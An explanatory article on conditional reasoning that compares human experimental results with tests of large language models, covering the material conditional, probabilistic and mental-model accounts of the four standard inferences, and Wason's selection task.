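# How language models and people reason with "if": conditional reasoning compared

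## What are conditionals, and why compare people and language models on them?

A conditional is a statement of the form "if p then q", such as "If Mary was at the wedding, then Sue was at the wedding." The part after "if" is the antecedent (p) and the part after "then" is the consequent (q). People use conditionals to predict, promise, threaten, give advice and lay down rules. Psychologists have studied which conclusions people draw from them for about sixty years. More recently, researchers have put the same questions to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

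Suppose someone accepts the sentence about the wedding and then learns that Mary was there, that Mary wasn't there, that Sue was there, or that Sue wasn't there. Each fact suggests a conclusion, and much of the research is about these four inferences. In *Conditional and Modal Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Holliday, Mandelkern and Zhang (2024) tested twenty-nine models on all four, using the wedding sentence among many others.

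| Inference | Form | The wedding | In classical logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modus ponens (MP) | if p then q; p; so q | Mary was there, so Sue was there | valid |
| Modus tollens (MT) | if p then q; not-q; so not-p | Sue was not there, so Mary was not there | valid |
| Affirming the consequent (AC) | if p then q; q; so p | Sue was there, so Mary was there | invalid |
| Denying the antecedent (DA) | if p then q; not-p; so not-q | Mary was not there, so Sue was not there | invalid |

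An inference is valid when its conclusion has to be true if its premises are. It is fairly obvious that MP is valid. MT takes a little more thought. If Mary had gone to the wedding, Sue would have gone too, but Sue didn't go, so Mary didn't either. AC and DA are both invalid for the same reason, which is that the sentence allows for Sue to have gone without Mary.

### The "if" of classical logic

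Classical logic, the kind in textbooks, has two truth values, true and false, and defines "if" with a truth table. Logicians call "if" in this sense the material conditional.

| p | q | if p then q |
|---|---|---|
| true | true | true |
| true | false | false |
| false | true | true |
| false | false | true |

A material conditional is false only when p is true and q is false, so it amounts to "not-p or q". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Logic of Conditionals* traces the definition to Philo of Megara, an ancient Greek logician. Gottlob Frege built it into modern logic in 1879. The definition works well in mathematics. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Indicative Conditionals* (2001), the philosopher Dorothy Edgington sets out a decent argument that the everyday "if" works the same way. Suppose a bag holds two balls, x and y, and all we know about their color is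 that at least one is red. We can then conclude that if x isn't red, y is. Yet this knowledge excludes only the case where neither ball is red. So excluding "p and not-q" seems to be enough for accepting "if p then q", as the table implies.

Most philosophers and linguists nevertheless reject the material conditional as the meaning of "if", and Holliday and colleagues call the rejection almost universal. One problem is that a false antecedent makes the conditional true whatever the consequent, as the bottom half of the table shows. Suppose someone warns, "If you touch that wire, you will get an electric shock", and nobody touches it. By the table, the warning was true even if the wire was dead, and so was "If you touch that wire, you will win a free holiday".

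A defender of the material reading can answer that once people know nobody touched the wire, they have no use for thoughts about what happens if somebody does, so they have no reliable intuitions that count against the reading. Edgington does not contest this where people are certain the antecedent is false, but people constantly use conditionals whose antecedents they merely think unlikely. A traveler who doubts that she will need to ring home still believes that if she does, she will need a phone number, but she does not believe that if she does, she will manage by telepathy. On the material reading, she should think both conditionals are probably true, because she thinks their shared antecedent is probably false.

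The other problem with the material conditional is that it becomes more probable as its antecedent becomes less probable. Holliday and colleagues illustrate this with a fair coin that may never be flipped. The probability that the coin will land heads if someone flips it is surely one half, however likely the flip is. But the material conditional is false only if someone flips the coin and it lands tails, so its probability is 50% if the flip is certain, 75% if there is an even chance of a flip, and 95% if the chance is one in ten. On this reading, putting the coin back in one's pocket would make it more likely to land heads if flipped. Edgington gives an example with a wider gap, in which someone is 90% sure that a candidate won't get a job offer and thinks it only 10% likely that she would decline one. The material conditional "if they offer her the job, she will decline" is then 91% probable.

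The best-known defense of the material conditional comes from the philosopher H. P. Grice, who held that such conditionals are true but misleading to assert. Similarly, a man who knows that John is in the pub and says "He is either in the pub or in the library" is being truthful but unhelpful. Edgington replies that the problem arises in what people believe, before they assert anything. The coin example seems to support her, because nobody in it is talking to anyone. A more recent defense, *In Defence of the Material Conditional* (2026), attributes the paradoxes to cognitive biases and argues that this "if" suits a kind of reasoning that science needs, about things that vary together without one causing the other.

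The dispute matters less for the four inferences than for other tests. Over and Evans point out in *Human Reasoning* (2024) that MP and MT are valid, and AC and DA invalid, in the logic of probability too. The dispute matters a good deal for tests that go beyond these four. Holliday and colleagues complain that many tests of people and models still score answers by the material conditional, so a good answer can be marked wrong.

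### Scoring people against logic

For decades psychologists used that answer key without much worry. The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget had argued that children's thinking develops toward a final stage of abstract, hypothetical reasoning, so adults ought to be able to reason correctly with "if". From the 1960s Peter Wason, at University College London, ran experiments in which adults often failed to do so. The method that developed around this work was strict. Experimenters excluded anyone with training in logic, told participants to assume that the premises were true, however arbitrary, asked what necessarily followed, and marked the answers right or wrong. Over and Evans remark that this is unusual in the study of the mind, since nobody calls a person irrational for forgetting a long list of words.

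People scored poorly on these inferences. In *Deductive Reasoning*, Evans averages eleven studies with 457 participants, all using abstract sentences about things like letters and numbers. People accepted MP nearly 100% of the time and MT about 60% of the time. They also accepted the two fallacies, AC and DA, about 40% of the time. The fallacy rates vary widely between studies. *Advanced Mathematical Study and the Development of Conditional Reasoning Skills* cites acceptance rates of about 75% for AC and 55% for DA, with rates for MP and MT similar to those Evans reports. Comparing how often models and people commit these fallacies therefore requires specifying which people and which sentences.

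Some of the supposed errors seem more reasonable when the sentences come from ordinary life. When people hear the promise "If you wash my car, I will give you ten dollars", most conclude that the speaker won't pay if the car isn't washed. This inference is DA, which is logically invalid. But Evans observes that the speaker is offering an incentive, and it would make no sense to pay someone who hadn't washed the car. If the promise is changed to a tip, "If you wash Dad's car, he will give you ten dollars", people become less willing to draw any of the four inferences, even MP, because Dad himself hasn't promised anything.

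Mary Henle, a psychologist, argued in 1962 that people whose answers are marked wrong may still be reasoning logically, but from premises other than the ones the experimenter had in mind. The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen challenged the answer key itself in 1981. By the time Evans reviewed forty years of this research in *Logic and human reasoning* (2002), few researchers in the field still thought logic was the right standard for most human reasoning. *Uncertain deduction and conditional reasoning* (Evans, Thompson and Over, 2015) supports this change by arguing that if everyday reasoning were a tricky specialist skill, most people would be incapable of intelligent action, which they plainly aren't.

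That argument has some force, though people can get through life quite well while making a steady number of mistakes. Charity also doesn't easily explain why about four people in ten don't draw MT. People who accept AC and DA may be reading "if" as "if and only if", which would make both inferences valid. But MT is valid on that reading too and, according to Over and Evans, on every other plausible one.

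Three main accounts of how people reason with "if" now compete. *Logic, probability, and human reasoning* (Johnson-Laird, Khemlani and Goodwin, 2015) defends the theory of mental models, which says that people imagine the possibilities the premises allow and accept a conclusion if none of those possibilities contradicts it. The probabilistic account, also called the new paradigm, says that people reason from degrees of belief and that their reasoning should be judged by probability theory. The pragmatic account says that people work out what a speaker would mean by the sentence in that situation and draw conclusions from that meaning. The three overlap, and a psychologist can accept parts of more than one. The theory of mental models explains MT most neatly. People who hear the wedding sentence first picture Mary and Sue both there, which gives them MP at once, while MT requires them to think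 of a further possibility in which both stayed away. There is still no consensus on how people understand "if", as *Causal conditionals and counterfactuals* acknowledges.

### What a language model is

A language model is a neural network, a program whose behavior depends on a huge set of numbers. In the first stage of training, called pre-training, the model repeatedly predicts the next word, or piece of a word, in a vast quantity of text. When a prediction is off, the training procedure adjusts the numbers slightly. At this stage, the model learns to handle conditionals only from patterns in the text, since nobody writes a rule for "if" into the program. People wrote most of that text, which includes logic textbooks and many examples of people denying the antecedent.

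Later training turns this predictor into something that answers questions and follows instructions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than a hundred independent experts, describes the usual methods. Developers train the model further on selected examples, reward outputs that human raters prefer, and, for tasks such as mathematics and programming, reward answers that turn out to be correct. These methods could favor different readings of a sentence like the one about the car. A rater may well prefer the natural reading, while a logic exercise with an answer key rewards the strict one.

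Models can also write out intermediate steps before they answer, which researchers call a chain of thought. A user can ask for these steps, or developers can train a model to produce long chains by default. A model trained this way is called a reasoning model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of a riddle about something dark that lives up high until it is ground and sits dry until it is drowned. A system without reasoning answered "sugar cube", while a reasoning system considered a pencil, coffee beans and a candle before settling on the coffee bean. A result about "language models" and conditionals therefore means little unless the reader knows which model was tested and whether it wrote out any reasoning first.

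### Three standards of comparison

Conditionals are convenient for comparing people with language models because the questions are short, both can answer in the same words, and there are decades of human answers to compare with. *Tracing the ongoing emergence of human-like reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) adds that conditionals involve literal meaning, context, reasoning and judgments of probability, so they test several parts of language understanding at once. *Evaluation of Deontic Conditional Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) uses one of Wason's tasks because psychologists already know which kinds of rule people find easier and can check whether models also do better on those.

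A comparison can measure a model's agreement with logic, probability theory, or people. To agree with logic, the model must accept MP and MT and reject AC and DA. To agree with probability theory, its degrees of confidence must be consistent with one another. It agrees with people if it gives the same answers they do, including the mistakes, in about the same proportions.

An argument that Evans and colleagues discuss shows how classical logic, people's judgments and probability theory can favor different answers. It starts from the conditional "If the UK builds more nuclear power plants the environment will be safer", adds that the UK will build more of them, and concludes that the environment will be safer. This is MP, so the conclusion follows by classical logic. Many people say it doesn't, because they don't believe the conditional. Suppose someone gives the conditional a probability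 of 20%, meaning that she thinks a safer environment is 20% likely if the plants are built, and is 90% sure that they will be. Probability theory then requires her confidence in the conclusion to be between 18% and 28%. The lower bound is 20% of 90%, and the upper bound adds the 10% chance that the plants aren't built, a case the premises don't cover. A model that answers "yes, it follows" agrees with classical logic but not with many people, and the reverse is true of a model that answers "no". A model that starts from the same two probabilities and puts the conclusion at "about 20%" satisfies probability theory, but a yes-or-no answer key can't score that answer.

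People's probability judgments don't always follow probability theory either. Singmann, Klauer and Over (2014), in *New normative standards of conditional reasoning and the dual-source model*, asked thirty participants, mostly students, how probable they found the premises of such arguments and then the conclusion. For MP, 87% of the answers fell inside the range that probability theory allows, compared with 45% expected from random answers. For MT, the figure was 63%, compared with 65% expected from random answers. The sample is small, but the difference between MP and MT fits the older yes-or-no results, in which MT was also harder.

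It also means that a model can improve by one standard while getting worse by the other. A model that accepts MT 60% of the time on abstract sentences does so about as often as the people in those experiments. A successor that accepts MT every time would be more logical but less like them.

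## How does the probabilistic account explain which conclusions people draw?

The probabilistic account begins with a procedure that the philosopher Frank Ramsey suggested in 1929, now known as the Ramsey test. To decide how strongly to believe "if p then q", a person supposes that p is true, changes their other beliefs only as much as consistency requires, and then judges how likely q is.

Suppose a zoo has 100 animals. There are 50 birds, 45 of which can fly, along with 15 bats, which can fly, and 35 other animals that can't. A keeper picks an animal at random, and a visitor says, "If it's a bird, it can fly." Supposing that it's a bird means setting aside the 50 animals that aren't. Of the 50 birds, 45 can fly, so we should be 90% confident in the visitor's remark.

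The calculation divides the probability of "p and q" by the probability of p, which by definition gives the conditional probability of q given p, written P(q|p). So anyone who follows the Ramsey test will take the probability of "if p then q" to be P(q|p). This is the conditional probability hypothesis, which Over and Evans also call the Equation. The material conditional has a different probability, 95%, because it is false only for the five flightless birds.

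The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti reached much the same view by thinking about bets. Someone who bets that the animal can fly if it's a bird wins on 45 of the animals and loses on five. If the keeper picks one of the other fifty, the bet is off and the stake is returned. De Finetti's conditional is likewise true when p and q are both true, false when p is true and q is false, and void when p is false. Wason had similarly noticed in 1966 that participants tended to call cases with a false antecedent irrelevant to whether a conditional was true. Over and Evans describe a later study in which Skovgaard-Olsen and colleagues found fewer such answers than de Finetti's truth table predicts. Skovgaard-Olsen's team noted that the table might predict the answers better if people sometimes take "if" to mean "if and only if". When people are asked directly how probable a conditional is, their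 answers mostly support the hypothesis, with exceptions where p has no bearing on q.

### Lewis's triviality result

In 1976 the philosopher David Lewis proved that the hypothesis has absurd consequences if conditionals are ordinary propositions, which are true or false in every situation. The zoo example is enough to show how the proof works.

The hypothesis leads to a contradiction if it holds for any reasonable state of belief, including the states people reach by learning something new. If the visitor learns that the chosen animal can fly, she becomes certain that if it's a bird, it can fly. If she learns that it can't fly, her confidence in the conditional drops to zero. For an ordinary proposition, her confidence before learning anything has to be the average of these two values, weighted by how likely she is to learn each fact. Sixty of the animals can fly and forty can't, so the average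 is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0, or 60%. But according to the hypothesis, it should be 90%. Philosophers call this a triviality result because the only way to avoid the contradiction is for P(q|p) to equal P(q) in every case, which would mean that nothing is ever evidence for anything else.

The usual reply is that a conditional need not be a proposition with ordinary truth conditions. The philosopher Ernest Adams had proposed this in 1965, before the proof existed. He held that conditionals have no probability of being true, only degrees of acceptability, which conditional probabilities measure. The proof does not apply to de Finetti's table either. Lewis's average counts the 15 bats in favor of the visitor's remark and the 35 other animals against it. De Finetti's table treats the bet as void for all of these animals, so only the birds count and the answer is 90% again.

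Adams's reply that conditionals aren't propositions raises two problems. Pfeifer and Douven (2014), in *Formal Epistemology and the New Paradigm Psychology of Reasoning*, point out that "and" joins propositions, so on this view conditionals can't occur in ordinary conjunctions, though people join them with "and" all the time. People also seem to learn something when they hear that John will stay down a grade if he fails his exam, and it isn't obvious what they learn if the sentence expresses no proposition. Pfeifer and Douven suspect that the triviality proofs are easier to escape than most philosophers believe. Psychologists can probably accept these problems, because the experiments mostly concern simple conditionals on their own.

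### Validity without certainty

Inferences from uncertain premises need a new definition of validity, which Adams supplied. The uncertainty of a statement is one minus its probability, and the uncertainty of a conditional premise, "if p, then q", is 1 − P(q|p). An inference is probabilistically valid, or p-valid, if the uncertainty of its conclusion can never exceed the sum of its premises' uncertainties.

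Over and Evans work through MP with the conditional "If Anne invests in the cryptocurrency scheme, then Carol will too." Suppose someone gives this a probability of 0.6 and thinks it 0.7 likely that Anne will invest. The uncertainties are 0.4 and 0.3, which add up to 0.7, so the probability that Carol invests shouldn't be below 0.3. The more exact limits, which gave the range of 18% to 28% for the argument about nuclear power, come from splitting the ways in which q can be true:

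P(q) = P(p)P(q|p) + P(not-p)P(q|not-p)

The premises fix everything here except P(q|not-p), the chance that Carol invests if Anne doesn't, which can be anything from 0 to 1. So P(q) must lie between P(p)P(q|p) and P(p)P(q|p) + 1 − P(p), here 0.42 and 0.72. A person who estimates P(q) at 0.95 is overconfident, and one who estimates it at 0.25 is underconfident. An estimate of 0.35 would satisfy Adams's definition but still be lower than probability theory allows.

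People keep within these limits better when they see the premises and conclusion together as one argument than when they judge each statement separately.

The paradoxes of the material conditional are also not p-valid. Suppose a scheme looks like a scam, so we are 99% sure that we won't invest in it. On the material reading, "We won't invest" entails "If we invest, our money will be in honest hands." On the probabilistic reading, the premise has an uncertainty of 0.01 but the conclusion's uncertainty may be 0.99, so the inference is not p-valid. Pfeifer and Douven report an experiment with neutral sentences about colors and shapes in which a clear majority of participants recognized that nothing follows from such premises.

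The probabilistic account also rejects the rule that lets one add conditions to an antecedent. *The New Paradigm and Mental Models*, by Baratgin, Douven and colleagues, gives the example "If you put milk in your tea, it will taste great." On the material reading, it follows that the tea will taste great if you put in milk and gasoline.

However, p-validity coincides with classical validity for the four standard inferences, so p-validity alone can't explain why so many people accept AC and DA. Explaining this also requires an idea about what people are doing when they say that a conclusion follows.

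### Oaksford and Chater's model

The psychologists Mike Oaksford and Nick Chater developed the best-known version of that idea. On their view, people who hear "if p then q" and then learn that q is true judge how likely p is given q, rather than whether p must be true. *Probabilities and Polarity Biases in Conditional Inference* (Oaksford, Chater and Larkin, 2000) models this with three numbers, where a is the probability of p, b is the probability of q, and e is the probability of an exception, meaning that q is false although p is true. Together, these numbers determine how often each combination of p and q occurs.

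| | q | not-q |
|---|---|---|
| p | a(1 − e) | ae |
| not-p | b − a(1 − e) | 1 − b − ae |

At the zoo, a is 0.5, b is 0.6 and e is 0.1, and the four cells hold 45, 5, 15 and 35 animals. For MP, the visitor learns that the animal is a bird, and 45 of the 50 birds can fly. For MT, she learns that it can't fly, and 35 of the 40 animals that can't fly aren't birds. For AC, she learns that it can fly, and 45 of the 60 animals that can fly are birds. For DA, she learns that it isn't a bird, and 35 of the 50 animals that aren't birds can't fly.

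The table below compares these predictions with human acceptance rates from a meta-analysis of experiments with abstract sentences, which Eva, Hartmann and Singmann cite in *A New Probabilistic Explanation of the Modus Ponens–Modus Tollens Asymmetry*. The fitted values use the average settings that best fit the model to published experiments (a = 0.54, b = 0.73 and e = 0.11).

| Inference | Model's formula | Zoo | Fitted values | People |
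|---|---|---|---|---|
| MP | 1 − e | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.97 |
| MT | (1 − b − ae)/(1 − b) | 0.875 | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| AC | a(1 − e)/b | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| DA | (1 − b − ae)/(1 − a) | 0.70 | 0.46 | 0.56 |

The account predicts the correct order in both cases, and it makes the conclusions of the two "fallacies" fairly probable. If most flying animals are birds, it is sensible to guess that a flying animal is a bird.

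Getting the order right is a weaker success than it looks, because other parameter values give other orders. The model ranks MP above AC, and MT above DA, only if q is more common than p. It ranks MP above MT, and AC above DA, only if a and b add up to more than 1. So the explanation requires people to have suitable beliefs about how common p and q are, even when the sentences are about letters and numbers. In *Conditional Probability and the Cognitive Science of Conditional Reasoning*, Oaksford and Chater answer that people carry over habits from everyday life, where a conditional usually comes up when its antecedent is likelier than normal. For example, people tend to consider whether swans are aggressive when there may be a swan nearby. Oaksford and Chater use the contrasting point, that most things are rare across all situations, to explain which cards people choose in Wason's selection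 task.

The fitted values come from the same work, which compared three models on 65 experiments with 2,774 participants. In the logical model, people read the conditional either as "if" or as "if and only if" and sometimes make errors. On average, this model accounted for 56% of the variation among the acceptance rates in an experiment. The probability model accounted for 84.5%, and a model based on mental model theory accounted for 88.4%. Oaksford and Chater prefer the probability model because it explains nearly as much while treating the answers as rational, with no added assumptions about mental processing. But the two better-fitting models each have three adjustable parameters to fit four acceptance rates, while the logical model has two. The comparison also treats the share of people who accept an inference as if it were each person's degree of confidence in it.

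Experiments that change the probabilities are a better test. The model predicts that people will accept MT, AC and DA more readily when the conclusion is probable to begin with, which could explain an effect of the word "not". Across seven studies, people accepted MT about 71% of the time when its conclusion contained a negation and about 38% of the time when it didn't. For DA, the figures were 60% and 39%. An example of MT without a negated conclusion is "If the letter is not A, the number is 4; the number is not 4; so the letter is A." Few letters are A's, so this conclusion is improbable from the start, while "the letter is not A" would be probable.

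A rival explanation is that people get lost in the double negative. Oaksford and colleagues therefore replaced negations with categories of high and low probability. In one experiment, they described a machine that prints colored shapes on cards and told participants how often each shape and color came up. People still favored the more probable conclusions. This is good evidence that probability matters, even in an abstract task. Probability may not explain everything about negation, though, because in another group's experiments the preference for negative conclusions seemed to disappear when a premise denied the letter A by naming a different letter, such as K.

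### The gap between MP and MT

The model does worst on the difference between the two valid inferences. People accept MP 97% of the time and MT 74% of the time, a gap of 23 points. With the average fitted values, the model produces a gap of 11 points.

The model has trouble fitting the human rates because the same number, e, affects both MP and MT. An MP rate of 97% requires exceptions to be very rare, which makes MT nearly certain too, unless almost everything is q. The model can reproduce the human rates for MP, MT and AC exactly, but only if b, the probability of q, is 0.93. It then predicts that only about 14% of people will accept DA, when 56% do. The problem isn't limited to abstract sentences. Eva and colleagues note that when Oaksford, Chater and Larkin designed materials for which the model predicted similar confidence in MP and MT, participants were still more confident in MP.

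The original model assumed that a person's probabilities stay fixed whichever premise she hears. As Eva and colleagues describe, Oaksford and Chater proposed in 2007 to drop this assumption for every inference except modus ponens (MP). Suppose you believe that if you turn the key, the car starts, and then learn that the car didn't start. You will suspect that the car is broken, and are unlikely to conclude that you didn't turn the key. Your suspicion lowers your confidence in the conditional and so weakens modus tollens (MT). Learning that the key was turned gives you no such reason to doubt the conditional.

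Over and Evans give an even clearer case. Someone knows that Arthur was taking the train from London to Edinburgh and believes that if he isn't in Edinburgh yet, he is somewhere else in Scotland. Then she learns that he missed the train and isn't in Scotland at all. If she applied MT, she would conclude that he is in Edinburgh, but she gives up the conditional instead. Over and Evans add that nobody has yet tested whether people's awareness of this weakness in MT explains why they accept it less often.

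The idea is plausible, but Eva and colleagues object that Oaksford and Chater say too little about how the probabilities change. The repaired model has one free parameter for MP and three more for the other three inferences, so its fit is unsurprising. Eva and colleagues propose a single rule for all four inferences. The reasoner learns the conditional, which raises P(q|p) to 1, and raises her confidence in the other premise part of the way toward certainty. She then adjusts the rest of her beliefs as little as possible. They measure the adjustment by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another.

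If λ is the fraction of the way she moves, her confidence in the conclusion of MP is λ + (1 − λ)P(p or q). For MT, it is λ + (1 − λ)P(not-p or not-q). At the zoo, 65 animals are birds or can fly, and 55 either aren't birds or can't fly. If she moves halfway, her confidence is 82.5% for MP and 77.5% for MT. In general, she is more confident in the conclusion of MP than of MT when "p and q" is more common than "neither p nor q", and less confident when it is less common.

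This repair is an improvement because it makes a prediction that could turn out false. But it describes the confidence of one idealized reasoner, which Eva and colleagues warn may not match the share of people who accept an inference. They also cite an earlier experiment that measured people's beliefs before and after they received new information, and the rule of smallest change didn't fit the results well. The difference between MP and MT remains the strongest evidence that a simple probabilistic model leaves something out.

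### The theory of mental models

The theory of mental models explains that difference without using probability. Johnson-Laird and colleagues propose that someone who hears "If it rained then it was cold" at first represents a single possibility, rain and cold, and leaves the others implicit. With more thought, she can make them explicit.

| | Rain | Cold |
|---|---|---|
| First model | yes | yes |
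| Added with effort | no | no |
| Added with effort | no | yes |

As with the wedding sentence, the first model is enough for MP, but MT requires one of the added models, here the possibility that it is neither raining nor cold. Holding several possibilities in mind strains working memory, so people often fail to draw MT. The meaning of a conditional can also rule out a possibility, as "If it rains then it'll pour" rules out pouring without rain.

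The theory also makes predictions well beyond conditionals. It predicts that people will fall for certain illusions because they represent what is true in each possibility and neglect what is false. Consider two statements about a table: "Either there is a pie on it or else there is a cake" and "Either there is no pie on it or else there is a cake." When asked whether both could be true at once, most people say yes, because they picture the cake on the table in each case. But the statements can't both be true, because "or else" means that exactly one half of each is true. If there is a cake, the first statement requires the pie to be absent and the second requires it to be present. If there is no cake, the first requires the pie to be present and the second requires it to be absent. The probabilistic account doesn't obviously predict this mistake.

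One finding about MT fits the theory less well. According to Over and Evans, people of higher general intelligence reject AC and DA more often in abstract tasks, as expected, but they also draw MT less often. If MT were difficult only because it requires holding several possibilities in mind, people with more capacity for this should presumably draw it more often.

Johnson-Laird and colleagues also criticize supporters of the probabilistic account for not describing the mental processes by which people carry out the Ramsey test. Oaksford and Chater never aimed to describe them. Their *Précis of Bayesian Rationality* (2009) presents the account as a rational analysis, which works out what problem the mind is solving and what a good solution would be, but leaves open which mental steps produce it. That is a fair description of the project, but it means the account is incomplete. The two theories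 could therefore both be partly right, if people estimate probabilities by imagining possibilities.

A related complaint is that neither probability nor logic explains how people cope with contradictions. When people are told that a gun fires if someone pulls the trigger, that someone pulled it, and that the gun didn't fire, most look for an explanation, such as an empty chamber. Johnson-Laird and colleagues say that people find one by simulating what might have happened. Baratgin and colleagues reply that networks of causal probabilities can represent such an explanation just as well, and that in both theories the explanation has to come from memory.

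A clever objection to the probabilistic account is that it yields a bad proof that God exists. "If God exists then atheism is wrong" is true, and de Finetti's table makes a conditional true only when its antecedent is true, so God must exist. Probabilists answer that people who call this conditional true are using "true" loosely, to mean that the consequent is certain, or nearly so, given the antecedent. That doesn't commit them to the antecedent. Johnson-Laird and colleagues find this answer implausible, because conditionals can surely be true or false in the ordinary sense. But it does follow from what probabilists already say about Lewis's proof.

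The objection with the most direct experimental support concerns the word "probably". If a plain conditional already expresses a probability, then "If the wine is Italian then it is red" should lead to much the same conclusions as "If the wine is Italian then it is probably red." But Johnson-Laird and colleagues report that people treat the two very differently when asked whether they mean that all Italian wines are red or only a large proportion. Baratgin and colleagues don't address this in their reply. A probabilist could say that both sentences express conditional probabilities, with a higher one for the plain sentence. That would explain the difference, but it would also bring e close to zero for plain conditionals, and a low e makes the gap between MP and MT hard to fit.

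Probabilists also criticize the theory, mainly for a change that Johnson-Laird and colleagues made to it in 2015. Earlier versions treated a fully worked-out conditional as a material conditional, and so had the same paradoxes. In the revised theory, "if p then q" is true only if all three possibilities in the table above are possible and the fourth, p without q, is impossible. This removes the paradoxes, since the fact that it didn't rain doesn't establish that rain and cold could occur together.

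The theory runs into trouble when it treats "or" in the same way. "Pat visited England or Italy" is now true if it is possible that she visited only England, possible that she visited only Italy and possible that she visited both. Baratgin and colleagues point out that all three are nearly always possible, so nearly every such statement becomes true, presumably even if Pat stayed at home. The revised theory also makes it invalid to infer "p or q" from p, a step on which basic theorems of probability depend. Johnson-Laird and colleagues anticipate this objection and reply that people are reluctant to make the inference. Yet when people judge probabilities, they generally rate "p or q" at least as probable as p. In *Paradigms, Possibilities, and Probabilities*, Oaksford, Over and Cruz (2019) argue that the revision wasn't needed, because the older theory could handle the inferences about possibility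 offered as evidence for the new one.

Since the revision, both sides reject the paradoxes, but they still disagree about exceptions. According to the revised theory, the zoo visitor who says "If it's a bird, it can fly" is wrong, because the keeper might have picked one of the five flightless birds. Probabilists think her remark deserves 90% confidence.

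## Why do people choose the cards they do in Wason's selection task?

In the selection task, which Wason introduced in 1966, people decide what evidence would show whether a conditional is true, rather than what follows from it, as they do with the four inferences.

Four cards lie on a table. Each has a letter on one side and a number on the other, and the sides facing up show A, K, 2 and 7. The rule is "If a card has an A on one side, it has a 2 on the other side." Which cards do you have to turn over to find out whether the rule is true of these four cards?

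In classical logic, the correct choice is A and 7, because only a card with an A on one side and no 2 on the other breaks the rule. The A card breaks it if the back isn't a 2, and the 7 breaks it if the back is an A. The K can't break the rule whatever is on its back, and neither can the 2, because the rule allows any letter to go with a 2. The four cards are p (A), not-p (K), q (2) and not-q (7), so the correct choice is p and not-q.

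Most people correctly choose the A, but few choose the 7. *Tversky and Kahneman's Cognitive Illusions* describes an early version with a rule about vowels and even numbers, in which only five of 128 students chose the correct pair. Another 46% chose the vowel and the even number, and 33% chose the vowel alone. *The Wason Selection Task* (Ragni, Kola and Johnson-Laird, 2017) later pooled 228 experiments and sorted them by whether the rule was abstract (about things like letters and numbers), everyday (about things like destinations and means of transport) or deontic (about what people must or may do).

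| Kind of rule | p and q | p alone | p, q and not-q | p and not-q (correct) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract | 39% | 36% | 5% | 19% |
| Everyday | 37% | 23% | 11% | 29% |
| Deontic | 19% | 13% | 4% | 64% |

These percentages cover only the four most common selections, so they overstate how well people do. In one experiment with an abstract version of the task, about 6% of the 351 participants chose the correct pair, and 39% made a selection that isn't in the table.

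The mistake is also hard to correct. In 1969 Wason tried to talk participants out of it, and in the most direct version he turned over the not-q card to show them a p on the back. Even so, only 42% chose correctly on their final attempt. Some people may misread the rule. Gebauer and Laming found that participants can take "one side" and "the other side" to mean the front and the back, which makes it correct to turn only the A card. But earlier experimenters had tried to rule out such misreadings, and their participants did no better.

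### Confirmation bias and matching bias

Wason's first explanation was confirmation bias, a tendency to look for evidence that supports a rule instead of evidence against it. A card with an A and a 2 would support the rule, so people turn the A and the 2. Jonathan Evans instead proposed matching bias, a tendency to choose the cards that the rule mentions. Those are also the A and the 2, so the original task can't separate the two explanations.

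Evans and Lynch separated them in 1973 by adding "not" to the rule while keeping the same kind of cards.

| Rule | Correct | Confirmation bias | Matching bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| If A, then 2 | A, 7 | A, 2 | A, 2 |
| If A, then not 2 | A, 2 | A, 7 | A, 2 |
| If not A, then 2 | K, 7 | K, 2 | A, 2 |
| If not A, then not 2 | K, 2 | K, 7 | A, 2 |

With the second rule, people still tend to choose the A and the 2. That is now the correct answer, because a card with an A and a 2 breaks the rule, but the word "not" probably hasn't made them better at logic. Oaksford and Chater (1994) pooled several such experiments in *A Rational Analysis of the Selection Task as Optimal Data Selection*. With the plain rule, an average of about 14 participants per experiment chose the number card that could confirm it and 6 chose the one that could falsify it. With "if p then not q", the averages were 5 and 15.

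This is strong evidence against confirmation bias, but matching bias explains choices well only for the number cards. When the rule begins "If not A", more people choose the K than the A, so they haven't ignored the "not". Evans and colleagues later reported that matching disappears if the cards carry explicit negations, such as "not 2" in place of 7. This suggests that people have trouble recognizing a 7 as a case of "not 2". Stahl, Klauer and Erdfelder disputed the finding in 2008.

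### Rules about what people must do

People do much better when they have to enforce a rule such as "If someone is drinking beer, they must be over 19." Most check the p and not-q cards, which here represent the beer drinker and the underage person. *Evaluation of Deontic Conditional Reasoning in Large Language Models* gives the similar example "If blood is spilled, the nurse must wear gloves", where the cards to check are "blood" and "no gloves".

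Familiarity isn't the whole explanation, because people also choose p and not-q for some unfamiliar rules. In an experiment by the psychologist Leda Cosmides, participants imagined being a tribal elder who enforces the rule that if a man eats cassava root, his face must be tattooed. They learned that cassava root was a rare aphrodisiac reserved for married men, and that only married men had tattoos. This rule led people to choose the cards for a man eating cassava root (p) and a man with no tattoo (not-q).

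Cosmides explained such results with a theory of social exchange, in which people have an innate ability to detect cheats, who take a benefit without meeting its conditions. Patricia Cheng and Keith Holyoak had proposed in 1985 that people instead learn pragmatic reasoning schemas, general rules for dealing with permissions and obligations. A nurse who breaks a rule about wearing gloves isn't obviously cheating anyone, so such rules fit the schemas more easily. Fiddick et al. (2000) propose a second specialized ability, for reducing risk in hazardous situations. This ability covers the glove rule, but adding an ability for each kind of rule makes the theory harder to refute.

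Both theories can explain why people sometimes choose cards that would be wrong in the original task. Oaksford and Chater give the example of immigration officers who apply the rule "If a passenger's form includes cholera, then they may enter the country", where the form lists inoculations. An officer should check people who are entering (q) and people who haven't had the inoculation (not-p). A traveler worried about unfair treatment should check people who have had the inoculation (p) and people who have been refused entry (not-q). In experiments with similar rules, people's choices changed with their role in this way. So people don't seem to be applying the logic of "if" more skillfully than in the original task.

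Ken Manktelow and David Over offered the simpler explanation that the deontic task has a different goal. A 16-year-old with a beer breaks the rule about drinking but doesn't make it false. Participants in the deontic task are therefore looking for violators, while those in the original task are trying to find out whether a claim is true. When Cosmides asked people to find out whether a deontic rule was in force, instead of enforcing it, their choices were much like those in the abstract task. This result also fits her own theory, since people doing this aren't looking for cheats.

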